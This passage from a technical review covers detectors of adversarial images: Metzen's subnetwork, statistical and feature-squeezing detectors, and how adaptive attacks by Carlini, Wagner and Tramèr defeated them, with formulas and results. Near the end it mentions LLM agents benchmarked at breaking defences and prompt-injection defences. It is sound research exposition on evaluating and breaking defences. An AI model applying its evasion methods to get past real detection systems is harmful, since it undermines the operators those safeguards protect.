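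A detectability of 90% can therefore describe different detectors. One might catch 90% of attacks and flag 10% of clean images, another might catch 80% and flag no clean images, and a third might catch every attack and flag 20% of clean images. The paper gives only the combined figure, so readers cannot tell how many clean images the system would reject.

The first tests used attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. They ran the one-step gradient-sign attack and both the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ versions of the basic iterative method and DeepFool. DeepFool has no fixed budget. The other $L_\infty$ attacks had budgets of one to four brightness levels per colour value, and the $L_2$ basic iterative method had budgets of 20 to 80 on the same scale. Changing every colour value by one level gives an $L_2$ distance of 55.

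Detectability was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that pushed it below 10%. An attack with a larger budget fools the classifier more often, but its perturbations are also easier to detect. Metzen and colleagues judged the attacks on both counts and found the one-step attack weakest and DeepFool strongest. The $L_2$ versions were slightly harder to detect than the $L_\infty$ ones.

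### Where to attach the branch

AD(2) worked best for the one-step and iterative attacks. Metzen and colleagues point out that the features there are more abstract than pixels but still have the resolution of the original image. Both properties seem useful for detecting these attacks. A gradient-sign perturbation shifts neighbouring values up and down in a fine pattern, which later layers blur when they reduce the resolution. At AD(0), the branch has to separate this pattern from the image's own texture without using the classifier's features.

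AD(4) worked best against DeepFool, and the paper doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its images end up just across a class boundary, with the two highest logits almost equal. After AD(4), the classifier only averages each feature map and takes weighted sums to get the logits, so a detector there can easily pick up a near-tie, which is uncommon among clean images. An attack that continues after the label changes doesn't leave this near-tie.

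### Larger images

Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The classifier was VGG16, an older and simpler convolutional network, and the detector branched off after its fourth pooling layer. They used 10,000 images for training but only 500 for testing, so differences of one or two percentage points in detectability mean little.

Detectability was at least 85% for all attacks but one. The exception was the iterative $L_2$ attack with a budget of 400, which is about one brightness level per value. A detector trained on this attack did no better than chance against it, but one trained on the same attack with a budget of 1,200 reached 78% on the budget-400 images. The weaker perturbations were therefore detectable, but the detector trained on them had not learned to detect them. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the optimiser got stuck.

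### Detecting attacks from outside the training set

That case is unusual, because a detector trained on small perturbations normally detects large ones much better than a detector trained on large perturbations detects small ones. This is probably because a larger budget leaves a stronger version of the same trace. Suppose the trace grows in proportion to the budget. A detector trained on clean images and perturbations of size 4 can separate them with a threshold of 2, but it will then classify a perturbation of size 1 as clean. A detector trained on perturbations of size 1 needs a threshold below 1, so it will also detect larger ones.

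Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, found that detection fell sharply when perturbations were smaller than those used in training. Their detector, trained on CIFAR-10 images attacked with ε = 0.03, recognised 99.97% of new images attacked at the same ε and all of those attacked at 0.1 or 0.3, but only 0.3% of those attacked at 0.01.

Transfer from one attack to another is harder to predict. The table gives the ImageNet detectability for each combination.

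| Attack in the test | Trained on one-step | Trained on iterative $L_\infty$ | Trained on iterative $L_2$ | Trained on DeepFool $L_2$ | Trained on DeepFool $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 89% | 88% | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| Iterative $L_\infty$ | 84% | 87% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Iterative $L_2$ | 66% | 74% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepFool $L_2$ | 61% | 66% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepFool $L_\infty$ | 80% | 83% | 69% | 83% | 91% |

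A detector trained on the one-step attack was only 11 points better than chance against DeepFool in $L_2$, whereas one trained on that version of DeepFool reached 84% accuracy against the one-step attack. Metzen and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. This makes sense if strong attacks leave only subtle traces, while weaker attacks leave both subtle and coarse ones. A detector trained on a weak attack can rely on the coarse traces alone, and would then miss attacks that don't leave them.

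The CIFAR-10 results fit the rule only in part. As it predicts, detectors trained on the iterative attack did well against the one-step attack, but not vice versa. But detectors trained on DeepFool, the strongest attack, did badly against the others. The attachment point may be the cause, since the DeepFool detectors on CIFAR-10 were attached at AD(4) and the rest at AD(2). If a detector at AD(4) mostly detects near-ties between classes, it will miss attacks that push inputs well past the decision boundary. Detectors trained on one version of the iterative attack also did well against the other version on CIFAR-10, but much less well on ImageNet. These results depend too much on the dataset and the design to be used to predict how a detector will do against a new attack.

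### An attacker who includes the detector

Metzen and colleagues also built an attacker with full knowledge of both networks. It modifies the basic iterative method so that each step weighs fooling the classifier against fooling the detector:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_n + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{cls}}(x_n, y)) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\mathrm{det}}(x_n, 1))\big]\Big)$$

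$J_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss for the correct class $y$. $J_{\mathrm{det}}(x, 1)$ is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial", so raising this loss lowers $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The attacker ignores the detector when σ = 0 and ignores the classifier when σ = 1. The perturbation budget was one brightness level, and the step size α was 0.25 because the attack needed small steps to work.

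When the two gradients have the same sign for a colour value, the value moves by the full 0.25 and can reach the edge of the budget in four steps. When the signs differ and σ is 0.4, the value moves by only 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.05 in the direction that fools the classifier, and would need twenty steps. The perturbation therefore builds up fastest where a single change helps against both networks. When the signs differ and σ is above one half, the value moves in the direction that fools the detector.

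An attacker with σ near 1 can fool the detector trivially by leaving the image unchanged, so Metzen and colleagues counted only attacked images that the classifier got wrong. Adding one term to a standard attack reduced detectability to close to chance at σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%.

Metzen and colleagues then hardened the detector with a form of adversarial training. Their procedure attacks each image with probability one half and draws σ at random between 0 and 1, so the detector trains against attackers with every balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. They report that training was stable without much tuning, although the detector and attacker could have kept undoing what the other had just learned.

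The hardened detector's detectability stayed above 70% for every σ, which is clearly better than chance but gives only modest protection. At 70%, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the true positive rate is 40 points above the false positive rate. A detector that flags 5% of clean images would therefore catch 45% of the successful attacks. The test attacker was also of the same type as the one used in training.

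Metzen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the hardened system is harder to fool. Fewer images may fool both networks, or those images may lie in such irregular places that an attacker following the gradient seldom finds them. The improvement would last only if there are fewer such images, because a more thorough attack may find images that a weaker one misses, as happened with logit pairing.

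### Other detectors of the time

Several groups designed detectors in early 2017. The designs differ in what the detector takes as input and in whether the classifier has to change. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built detection into the classifier as an additional class. They trained a network, attacked it, and then trained a new network on two clean images for every adversarial one, labelling all the adversarial images "outlier". The whole network learns to detect attacks, and any probability it assigns to the outlier class is taken from the ordinary classes. For handwritten digits, this reduced accuracy on clean images from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network labelled about 0.5% of clean digits as outliers.

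The network can now assign an attacked image to the outlier class, its correct class or a wrong class. When attacks were computed on the new network itself, it assigned less than 0.1% of images attacked by the gradient-sign method at a budget of 0.2 or more to a wrong class. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes only the few pixels that most favour a target class, succeeded 16.2% of the time, and the network assigned the other 83.8% of images to the outlier class.

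As with the detector subnetwork, detection transferred well in only one direction. An outlier class trained on the saliency-map attack caught 96.6% of gradient-sign images at a perturbation budget of 0.275, but one trained on the gradient-sign method caught 9.6% of saliency-map images. The method did worst on Android malware, where the outlier class rarely caught anything, but it forced the saliency-map attacker to change an average of 5.8 features per program instead of 2.3. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples*, it was unclear whether the method would scale, because the tests used very small networks with few classes.

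The same paper applies a statistical test that compares the pixel values of a batch of inputs with those of clean data and needs no trained detector. On digits, the test reliably detected an attack from 50 gradient-sign images or 100 saliency-map images. However, it cannot identify which images in a mixed batch are adversarial, and adding clean images to the batch weakens it.

Gong and colleagues used a separate network that takes only the pixels as input, so it can run in front of any classifier without access to the classifier's layers. It correctly labelled over 99% of both clean and attacked images on three datasets. These results look better than Metzen and colleagues', possibly because the perturbations were larger. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.03, or nearly eight brightness levels, compared with one to four in Metzen and colleagues' experiments. Gong and colleagues also perturbed the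 attacked images a second time to fool the detector, and it still flagged all of them. Both rounds used gradient-sign methods, so the second perturbation probably left the same kind of trace as the first.

Gong and colleagues' detector failed to transfer between gradient-sign and saliency-map attacks in either direction, but training on a mixture of the two brought accuracy back above 99% for both. They compare the failure to that of a network trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another.

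### Statistics in place of a trained branch

A detector trained on examples of attacks covers only an unknown fraction of the possible attacks. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) raised this objection to Metzen and colleagues' design in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, and added that no one had tested it on random noise. They wanted measures based on the inherent properties of adversarial images, regardless of the algorithm that produced them.

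Their density measure compares the image with the training images of the class that the network predicts. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer and $X_t$ the training images of the predicted class $t$, the density is

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{s^2}\right)$$

where $s$ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. A cat photograph that the network takes for a dog should lie farther from the training dogs than a real dog does, and so get a lower density. The uncertainty measure runs the network 50 times on the same image, each time with a random selection of units switched off (a technique known as dropout), and records how much the outputs vary.

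A logistic regression, a linear classifier, combines the two measures. It trains on adversarial images from four attacks, so the method isn't wholly independent of them, but it has only three numbers to fit. Feinman and colleagues also included among the harmless images some with noise of the same size as the attacks.

The reported ROC-AUC is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance is 50% for both ROC-AUC and detectability, but they are different quantities and can't be compared directly. For CIFAR-10, the table also shows how often each measure moved in the expected direction compared with the clean original.

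| Attack | Uncertainty rises | Density falls | ROC-AUC, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | 74.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Iterative, stopped once the label changes | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Iterative, continued well beyond that | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Saliency map | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, fewest pixels | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

The network is usually less certain about the adversarial image than about the clean one when the iterative attack stops at the boundary, but almost always more certain when the attack continues past it. This supports the idea that DeepFool, which also stops at the boundary, can be detected through near-ties in the last layers. Uncertainty alone is a poor detector because an attacker can remove it by taking more steps.

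Detectors may still flag inputs that are harmless but unfamiliar. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) trained a detector on simulated particle collisions, both clean and adversarially altered, and tested it on real collisions recorded in 2012 by the CMS experiment at CERN. At strict thresholds, the detector still classified about 80% of the clean events as clean. It also flagged some unaltered real events. Among the simulated events, the false alarms repeatedly fell on the same clean ones, so chance variation in training does not explain them.

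### Why tiny perturbations should be detectable

It is surprising that a network can detect perturbations that people can't. Metzen and colleagues explain it with a hypothesis by Tanay and Griffin about where class boundaries lie. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Natural images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images, close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.
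2. The classifier's boundaries run close to this surface and almost parallel to it, so the shortest way to a wrong class leads off the surface.
3. An attack picks similar directions for different images.
4. A network of moderate size can learn these directions from training images and recognise them in new ones.

If all this holds, the detector can flag a new adversarial image without knowing its correct class.

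The experiments support the last two premises for the attacks tried, since the detectors worked on images they had not trained on. Researchers already knew of universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. These suggest that attacks have something in common, but there are many of them, with little resemblance to one another. The detectors could therefore have failed, because an attack that chose irregularly among so many patterns would be hard for them to learn.

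The evidence for the first two premises is weaker, because a detector would work equally well on any regular trace left by an attack, whether or not that trace was related to the surface of natural images. The one-step attack, for instance, changes every value by exactly ε. It was among the easiest attacks for Metzen and colleagues' detector and the hardest for Feinman and colleagues' density and uncertainty measures on CIFAR-10, even though Feinman and colleagues used perturbations about three times as large as the largest in Metzen and colleagues' tests. The networks also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the detector partly learned patterns specific to particular attack algorithms.

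Grosse and colleagues argue more generally that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training data, since the network would otherwise classify them correctly. This argument isn't convincing, because networks also misclassify ordinary test images. Even if the distributions differ, a test may detect the difference in a large batch of images without being able to identify any single image as adversarial.

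These results do not cover untested attacks. The regular directions of the perturbations come from the search algorithm, which an attacker can change. Metzen and colleagues' adaptive attacker found many images within one brightness level of the originals that fooled both the classifier and the plain detector. They proposed that future attackers add randomness to make perturbations less regular, and that future detectors train on many kinds of attack at once. Within a few months, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed all four groups' detectors with optimisation-based attacks.

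## Detectors against attackers who know about them

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers, including those of Metzen, Grosse, Gong, Feinman and their colleagues. They ran their $L_2$ attack for three attackers, one who knows nothing of the detector, one who knows it fully, and one who can only train a substitute for it. The attack nearly always succeeds, so its success rate is a poor measure of a detector, and they instead compared how much the attacker had to change an image with and without the detector.

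They used the same ResNet design as Metzen and colleagues for the detector subnetwork and trained it on a fixed set of attacked images. It detected 99% of images from two simple attacks, the one-step gradient-sign method and the saliency-map attack. Against the stronger attack, still aimed only at the classifier, the best detector they could train flagged 81% of the attacked images and 28% of the clean ones. Its accuracy on an equal mix of attacked and clean images was 76.5%, but a system that rejects more than a quarter of clean images would be of little use. Training was difficult and depended heavily on the optimiser and the initial weights, so Metzen and colleagues might have got a better detector from the same design.

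An attacker with full knowledge defeated the detector completely. Images that fooled both the classifier and the detector were a mean distance of 0.227 from the originals, compared with 0.169 when the attacker had to fool only the classifier. A distance of 0.227, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about one brightness level, which is too little to notice.

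### Classifier and detector as one network

A detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can follow its gradient too. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into a single classifier with one extra class. If $Z_F$ stands for the classifier's logits and $Z_D$ for the detector's output, which is positive for images that it flags, the merged classifier is

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes} \\ (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for the extra class} \end{cases}$$

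The largest logit for the cat photograph is 4. If the detector's output is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 4 = 6, so the merged classifier outputs "adversarial". If the detector's output is −0.5, the extra class gets 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the merged classifier still outputs "cat". As long as the largest logit is positive, the merged classifier makes the same decisions as the original pair. An attacker can run an ordinary attack on the merged classifier, and any image that it classifies as "dog" has also passed the detector.

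This removes the main reason to expect detection to be easier than classification. If ordinary training leaves a ten-class network with errors close to almost every image, adding an eleventh class and a fixed set of attacked images is unlikely to remove all of those errors. A detector could still succeed, because the merged classifier could in principle be robust.

Grosse and colleagues' extra class is already part of the classifier, so an attacker doesn't need to merge a detector with it. The table compares this defence with the other detectors for which the attacker had to move images farther. The percentages are the shares of attacked images that each detector flagged when the attacker ignored it, and the distances are means.

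| Detector | Data | Flagged, attacker unaware | Distance without detector | Distance, attacker fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on the pixels | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector subnetwork | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | Most | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
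| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

The two detectors with the best results against an unaware attacker on MNIST gave almost no protection against an informed one. On CIFAR-10 they did badly even against the unaware attacker, flagging 40% of clean images when set to detect 70% of attacks. Grosse and colleagues' statistical test for batches had worked on 50 digits altered by the gradient-sign method, but it failed to distinguish 100 digits attacked with the stronger method from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images.

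### Dropout and density

Feinman and colleagues' dropout uncertainty was the hardest detector to defeat. Attacking the merged classifier was not enough, as the detector still flagged 60% of the attacked images. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the uncertainty measure, which uses probabilities instead of logits and so gives an attacker a poor gradient to follow. They then attacked several random versions of the network at once and succeeded 98% of the time.

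Dropout still forced the attacker to make larger changes, because the perturbation had to work whichever units were switched off. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance between original and adversarial images rose about fivefold to 1.1, or five brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly. Carlini and Wagner say this is still imperceptible, but they consider dropout the only one of the ten methods that they did not completely break. They also consider randomisation the most promising direction for new work.

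Evading the density measure on MNIST took an even larger change, 3.81, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 the measure was useless, since 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their clean originals. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell for over 90% of the images attacked with a different version of the Carlini-Wagner method. The two groups also used different networks, and these differences may explain the contrast. But a measure that rises or falls depending on such choices can't reflect a general property of adversarial images.

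### Blank borders

Some detectors worked only because of a peculiarity of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The last patterns therefore hardly occur in ordinary images, but they had much larger weights in adversarial digits than in clean ones.

Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and looked for the cause. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 grid, and the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist almost entirely of border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training images. An ordinary attack changes the border slightly, so the test was in effect checking whether the border was still blank. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, the test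 found no difference between clean and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the last patterns unchanged.

Another apparent gain depended on the network used for comparison. Bhagoji and colleagues kept only the first few patterns for classification. With 25 patterns, a simple fully connected network became nearly three times as hard to attack as with all 784. However, it was still easier to attack than almost any ordinary undefended convolutional network. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to a convolutional network, it made no difference.

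### When the attacker cannot see the detector

Metzen and colleagues had pointed out that a detector's output can stay inside the system. To test how much this helps, Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on separate halves of the data and attacked one with full knowledge of the classifier. The resulting images evaded the other detector 84% of the time. This rose to 98% when the attack aimed for a larger margin, which took 28% more distance. (They say this test was on MNIST, although the detector belonged to a CIFAR-10 network, so the label is probably a slip.)

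The extra class was tested against an attacker with access to neither the classifier nor the detector. Against an ordinary network, such an attacker succeeded 98% of the time with a mean distance of 5.1. Adding the extra class left the success rate unchanged and raised the distance to 5.3. An attacker who knows an ordinary network needs a distance of only 2.05, so almost all of the increase from 2.05 to 5.3 came from hiding the classifier. Dropout protected about as well against a fully informed attacker as against one who had only a substitute network, since a perturbation that works on many random versions of one network usually also works on another network.

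These substitutes had the same design as the real system and similar training data. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) warns that even networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally, and that the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The 98% figures come from attacks with no fixed budget, so the two findings are compatible. An attacker with a small budget and a poor substitute could well fail, but a designer can seldom be sure how good the attacker's substitute is.

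### Detectors trained against their attackers

Defenders can object that Carlini and Wagner tested a detector trained on a fixed set of attacks. The distance of 0.227 is weak evidence about Metzen and colleagues' hardened version, which was trained against adaptive attacks.

*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) combines detection with adversarial training. It attaches small networks to the early layers of an adversarially trained classifier and trains them to place images of the same class close together. For each new image, the system finds the ten nearest training images in each network's output space. If too many of them belong to a class other than the predicted one, it rejects the image.

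On photographs of house numbers, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the classifier alone withstood 22.59% of PGD attacks, and adding the detector raised this to 79.69%. When the attack was designed to evade the detector as well, the classifier alone withstood 28.89%, and adding the detector raised this to 51.32%. The detector's contribution fell from 57 percentage points to 22, which is still considerable. On handwritten digits, it fell from 6 points to 3. But the detector's designers also created the attack meant to evade it, and a better attack might reduce the contribution further.

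That happened to a related design by Yin and colleagues, which Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected to withstand their attacks. It has ten detectors, one for each class of CIFAR-10. The dog detector, for example, is trained to accept clean photographs of dogs and to reject photographs of other things that an attack has altered so that the detector would accept them as dogs. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. In the other, the system picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low.

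Yin and colleagues had tested both versions with adaptive attacks. In the first version, however, the attack raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes, even if the classifier had named a different class. It could spend its budget on satisfying the ship detector when the classifier's answer was "dog". Tramèr and colleagues attacked each wrong class in turn and kept the best result. Robust accuracy with detection, at a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, changed as follows:

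| Version | Original adaptive attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a detector for each class | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

These figures are probably close to the truth. Doubling the attack steps and using ten random starts lowered them by only one more percentage point, and the networks showed no sign of gradient masking. So adversarial training does make detectors harder to evade. But 37% is less than PGD training achieves for a plain classifier, even though a plain classifier has to get the class right and can't reject anything. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because each detector learns to reject attacked images of other classes but not to accept attacked images of its own. Training every detector on both might work better.

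### Comparing an image with altered copies

Several detectors measure the same difference that stability training penalises, between the outputs for an image and for altered copies of it, but do so while the system is in use. They assume that this difference is larger for adversarial images than for clean ones. Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), makes the copies by reducing the number of colour levels and smoothing the image. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system rejects the image if the outputs before and after squeezing differ by more than a threshold.

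The feature-squeezing detector had a reported accuracy of 99.74% on an equal mix of clean images and images from two simple attacks. Against Carlini-Wagner attacks, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. None of these attackers knew about the squeezing. Within months, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) described an attack that finds images that the network misclassifies the same way before and after squeezing, so the difference between its two outputs stays below the detection threshold. According to *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018), existing attacks also readily bypassed the detector at stronger settings, with little visible distortion.

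Roth and colleagues (2019) used random noise instead. Let $m_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over another class $i$, measured in logits. Their test looks at how much of this lead disappears when one adds noise η to the image:

$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[m_i(x + \eta)\right]$$

Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1 on a clean photograph and by 0.8 on noisy copies, a difference of 0.2. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes might produce an image where the wrong class leads by 0.1 but trails by 2 on noisy copies, a difference of 2.1. If the attack continues well past the boundary, the wrong class might lead by 10 on the image and by 4 on noisy copies, a difference of 6. A detector that flags differences above 1 would catch both attacks. Roth and colleagues reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

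Tramèr and colleagues looked for adversarial images between these two extremes, where the top class has an ordinary lead that persists when noise is added. Their attack made the logits of a cat photograph match those of a real photograph from another class. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also took the noise into account, the detection rate fell to zero, below the false positive rate.

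Randomness had seemed the most promising approach in 2017, but it helped little here, even though the version of the test with ten kinds of noise ran each image through the network thousands of times. The test depended on a regularity in existing attacks that a new attack could avoid. Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the test would work with an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are much harder to match to those of another image.

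Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to detect adversarial images with two checks. An image passes if the classifier's output hardly changes when noise is added and an attack can change the image's class within a few steps. Adversarial images close to the decision boundary should fail the first check, and those far past it should fail the second. Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial images that passed both. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

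Hu and colleagues' own adaptive attack had missed this for two reasons. It optimised for four goals at once without balancing them, and their version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Their results hinted at a problem, because two loss functions that normally perform within a few percentage points of each other had success rates of 8.5% and 32%. The defence used the same code to count attack steps, so the missing sign step probably weakened the detector as well.

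A detector for speech recognition also failed. It transcribed the opening of a recording separately and checked whether the result matched the opening of the full transcription. Tramèr and colleagues fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. Fooling the detector as well raised the median change to the sound wave only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

### Faulty tests and automated attacks

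By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still used known attack techniques to circumvent all thirteen defences they examined, several of which were not detectors. They concluded that the problem with the tests was how people applied these techniques.

Sometimes a defence seems robust only because of a programming error. Sabre, a defence that filters and reconstructs an image before classifying it, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Nicholas Carlini found signs of gradient masking in the published results and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. After he corrected one line, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Its designers then changed the defence and added a component that their paper had not described, but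 this version contained a second bug. Sabre is not a detector, but the same kind of error can affect any defence whose designers judge it by whether their own attack fails.

Automated tests would make such errors less likely, but detectors are difficult to test automatically. AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks used for the RobustBench ranking, cannot run directly on many defences that reject inputs. Tramèr and colleagues could compare it with their own attacks on four defences. On two of these, AutoAttack succeeded only partially, while their attacks succeeded completely. They argued that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could test every defence thoroughly.

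AI agents that write their own attack code might change this. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 51 implementations of published defences and added 24 simplified ones from a course for students. An agent receives the code of a defence and must return perturbed versions of 1,000 images. It succeeds if the accuracy on them is less than half the accuracy on clean images. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* gives these success rates:

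| Attacker | Simplified defences | Published defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Most of the agents' failures had little to do with how robust the defences were. In an earlier round, the best agent got 31 of the 51 published defences running in the required form and obtained a usable gradient for 22, but defeated only 11. No agent defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions it lacked. Surviving such an attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. A successful attack is not conclusive either, since Carlini and colleagues may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defences. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

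The same problem has reappeared in defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model acting as an agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined ten of these defences and found that tests with fixed attacks often overestimate how well the defences work.

### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report a detector's true and false positive rates separately, and to include at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. A combined figure such as detectability hides the number of false alarms. A false positive rate of 28%, as with the detector subnetwork, means 280,000 false alarms for every million clean images, compared with 10,000 at 1%. (They did not always follow the rule themselves, since they give no false positive rate for dropout against the stronger attack.)

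Carlini and Wagner also recommended that researchers release their code and test on more than MNIST, starting with a strong iterative attack and then showing that an attacker who knows about the detector cannot evade it. Code for seven of the ten methods they studied was unavailable, even on request, so they had to rebuild those methods and may not have matched the originals exactly. By 2020, code was available for all thirteen defences in the later study.

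Tramèr and colleagues added rules for the adaptive attack itself. The attack should be as simple as possible, and a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack, which was not true in Yin and colleagues' tests. If the defence uses randomness, the attack should average over it at every step, because repeating an attack with poor gradients rarely helps.

A tester should be suspicious if an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, or if robust accuracy stays above zero even with a very large budget. With a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, for example, an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, so if a classifier still appears to recognise some digits, the attack was probably poor. Tramèr and colleagues advise against treating any list of existing attacks, including their own, as a sufficient test, because a designer can always build a defence that stops those attacks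 without being robust. The main test should be an attack written for the specific defence.

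## Mitigation without correct classification

A system can limit the damage from an adversarial perturbation without classifying the image correctly. Metzen and colleagues made this case for their detector subnetwork, using the example of a face-recognition system that detects a possible attack while verifying someone's identity and refers the case to a human. The classifier's mistake then does no harm because nobody acts on it.

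The argument assumes that the detector flags the attack, that it flags few clean inputs, that a safe fallback exists, and that the fallback has the capacity to handle everything the detector sends it. Carlini and Wagner undermined the first assumption for attackers who know about the detector. The other assumptions depend largely on the system around the detector, so they can hold in one deployment and fail in another that uses the same network.

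### A passport gate, a photo site and a car

Face verification is the best example of how detection can help without correct classification. An automatic passport gate that flags a traveller's picture can call an officer. The attacker chose the perturbation to fool a network, and it has little effect on an officer who looks at the traveller's face. The officer also learns that someone may be manipulating the gate, which a perfectly robust classifier would not reveal. Metzen and colleagues suggest passing on such a warning. A false alarm delays an honest traveller by a minute or two.

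This only works where there is an officer. A bank that verifies a customer's face at night may have nobody to ask, so its fallback is to refuse the login, which protects the account but prevents the customer from using it.

A website that checks uploaded photographs for banned material can send flagged ones to a moderator. With ten million uploads a day and a false positive rate of 1%, moderators would receive about 100,000 clean photographs a day. If each moderator can judge 1,000 a day, the site needs 100 moderators just for the false alarms. The site must also decide whether to publish flagged photographs before they are reviewed. If it does, an attacker's banned photograph may stay up for several hours. If it doesn't, it delays people who did nothing wrong, which matters much more for a picture that warns people of a fire than for a holiday picture.

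A moving car cannot decline to act, and whether it should brake, steer or carry on depends on what is ahead. Metzen and colleagues propose handing over to a person, which suits a machine that can stop first. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over at 100 km/h, the car travels about 280 metres under the control of a system that has just flagged its input as unreliable. Braking hard at every alarm is also dangerous when there is traffic behind.

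False alarms would also be frequent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false positive rate of 1% means over a thousand false alarms an hour, in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike. The designer could have the car check the camera's output against other sensors and a map before reacting. But the car then needs a second way of perceiving the road that is good enough to drive on, at least until it can stop, and that second system has the same classification problem.

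### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that catches most attacks can produce almost nothing but false alarms, because attacks are usually rare. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The best detector subnetwork that Carlini and Wagner could train flagged 81% of attacked images and 28% of clean ones. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The detector flags 81 of the attacks and 27,972 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so only 0.3% of its alarms are correct. The table below also gives results for lower false positive rates, with review time based on one minute per alarm.

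| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Alarms that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 81 | 27,972 | 0.3% | 468 hours |
| 1% | 81 | 999 | 7.5% | 18 hours |
| 0.1% | 81 | 100 | 45% | 3 hours |
| 0.01% | 81 | 10 | 89% | 1.5 hours |

The lower rows are optimistic because the table keeps the share of attacks caught at 81%. Raising the detector's threshold to reduce false positives normally reduces that share too.

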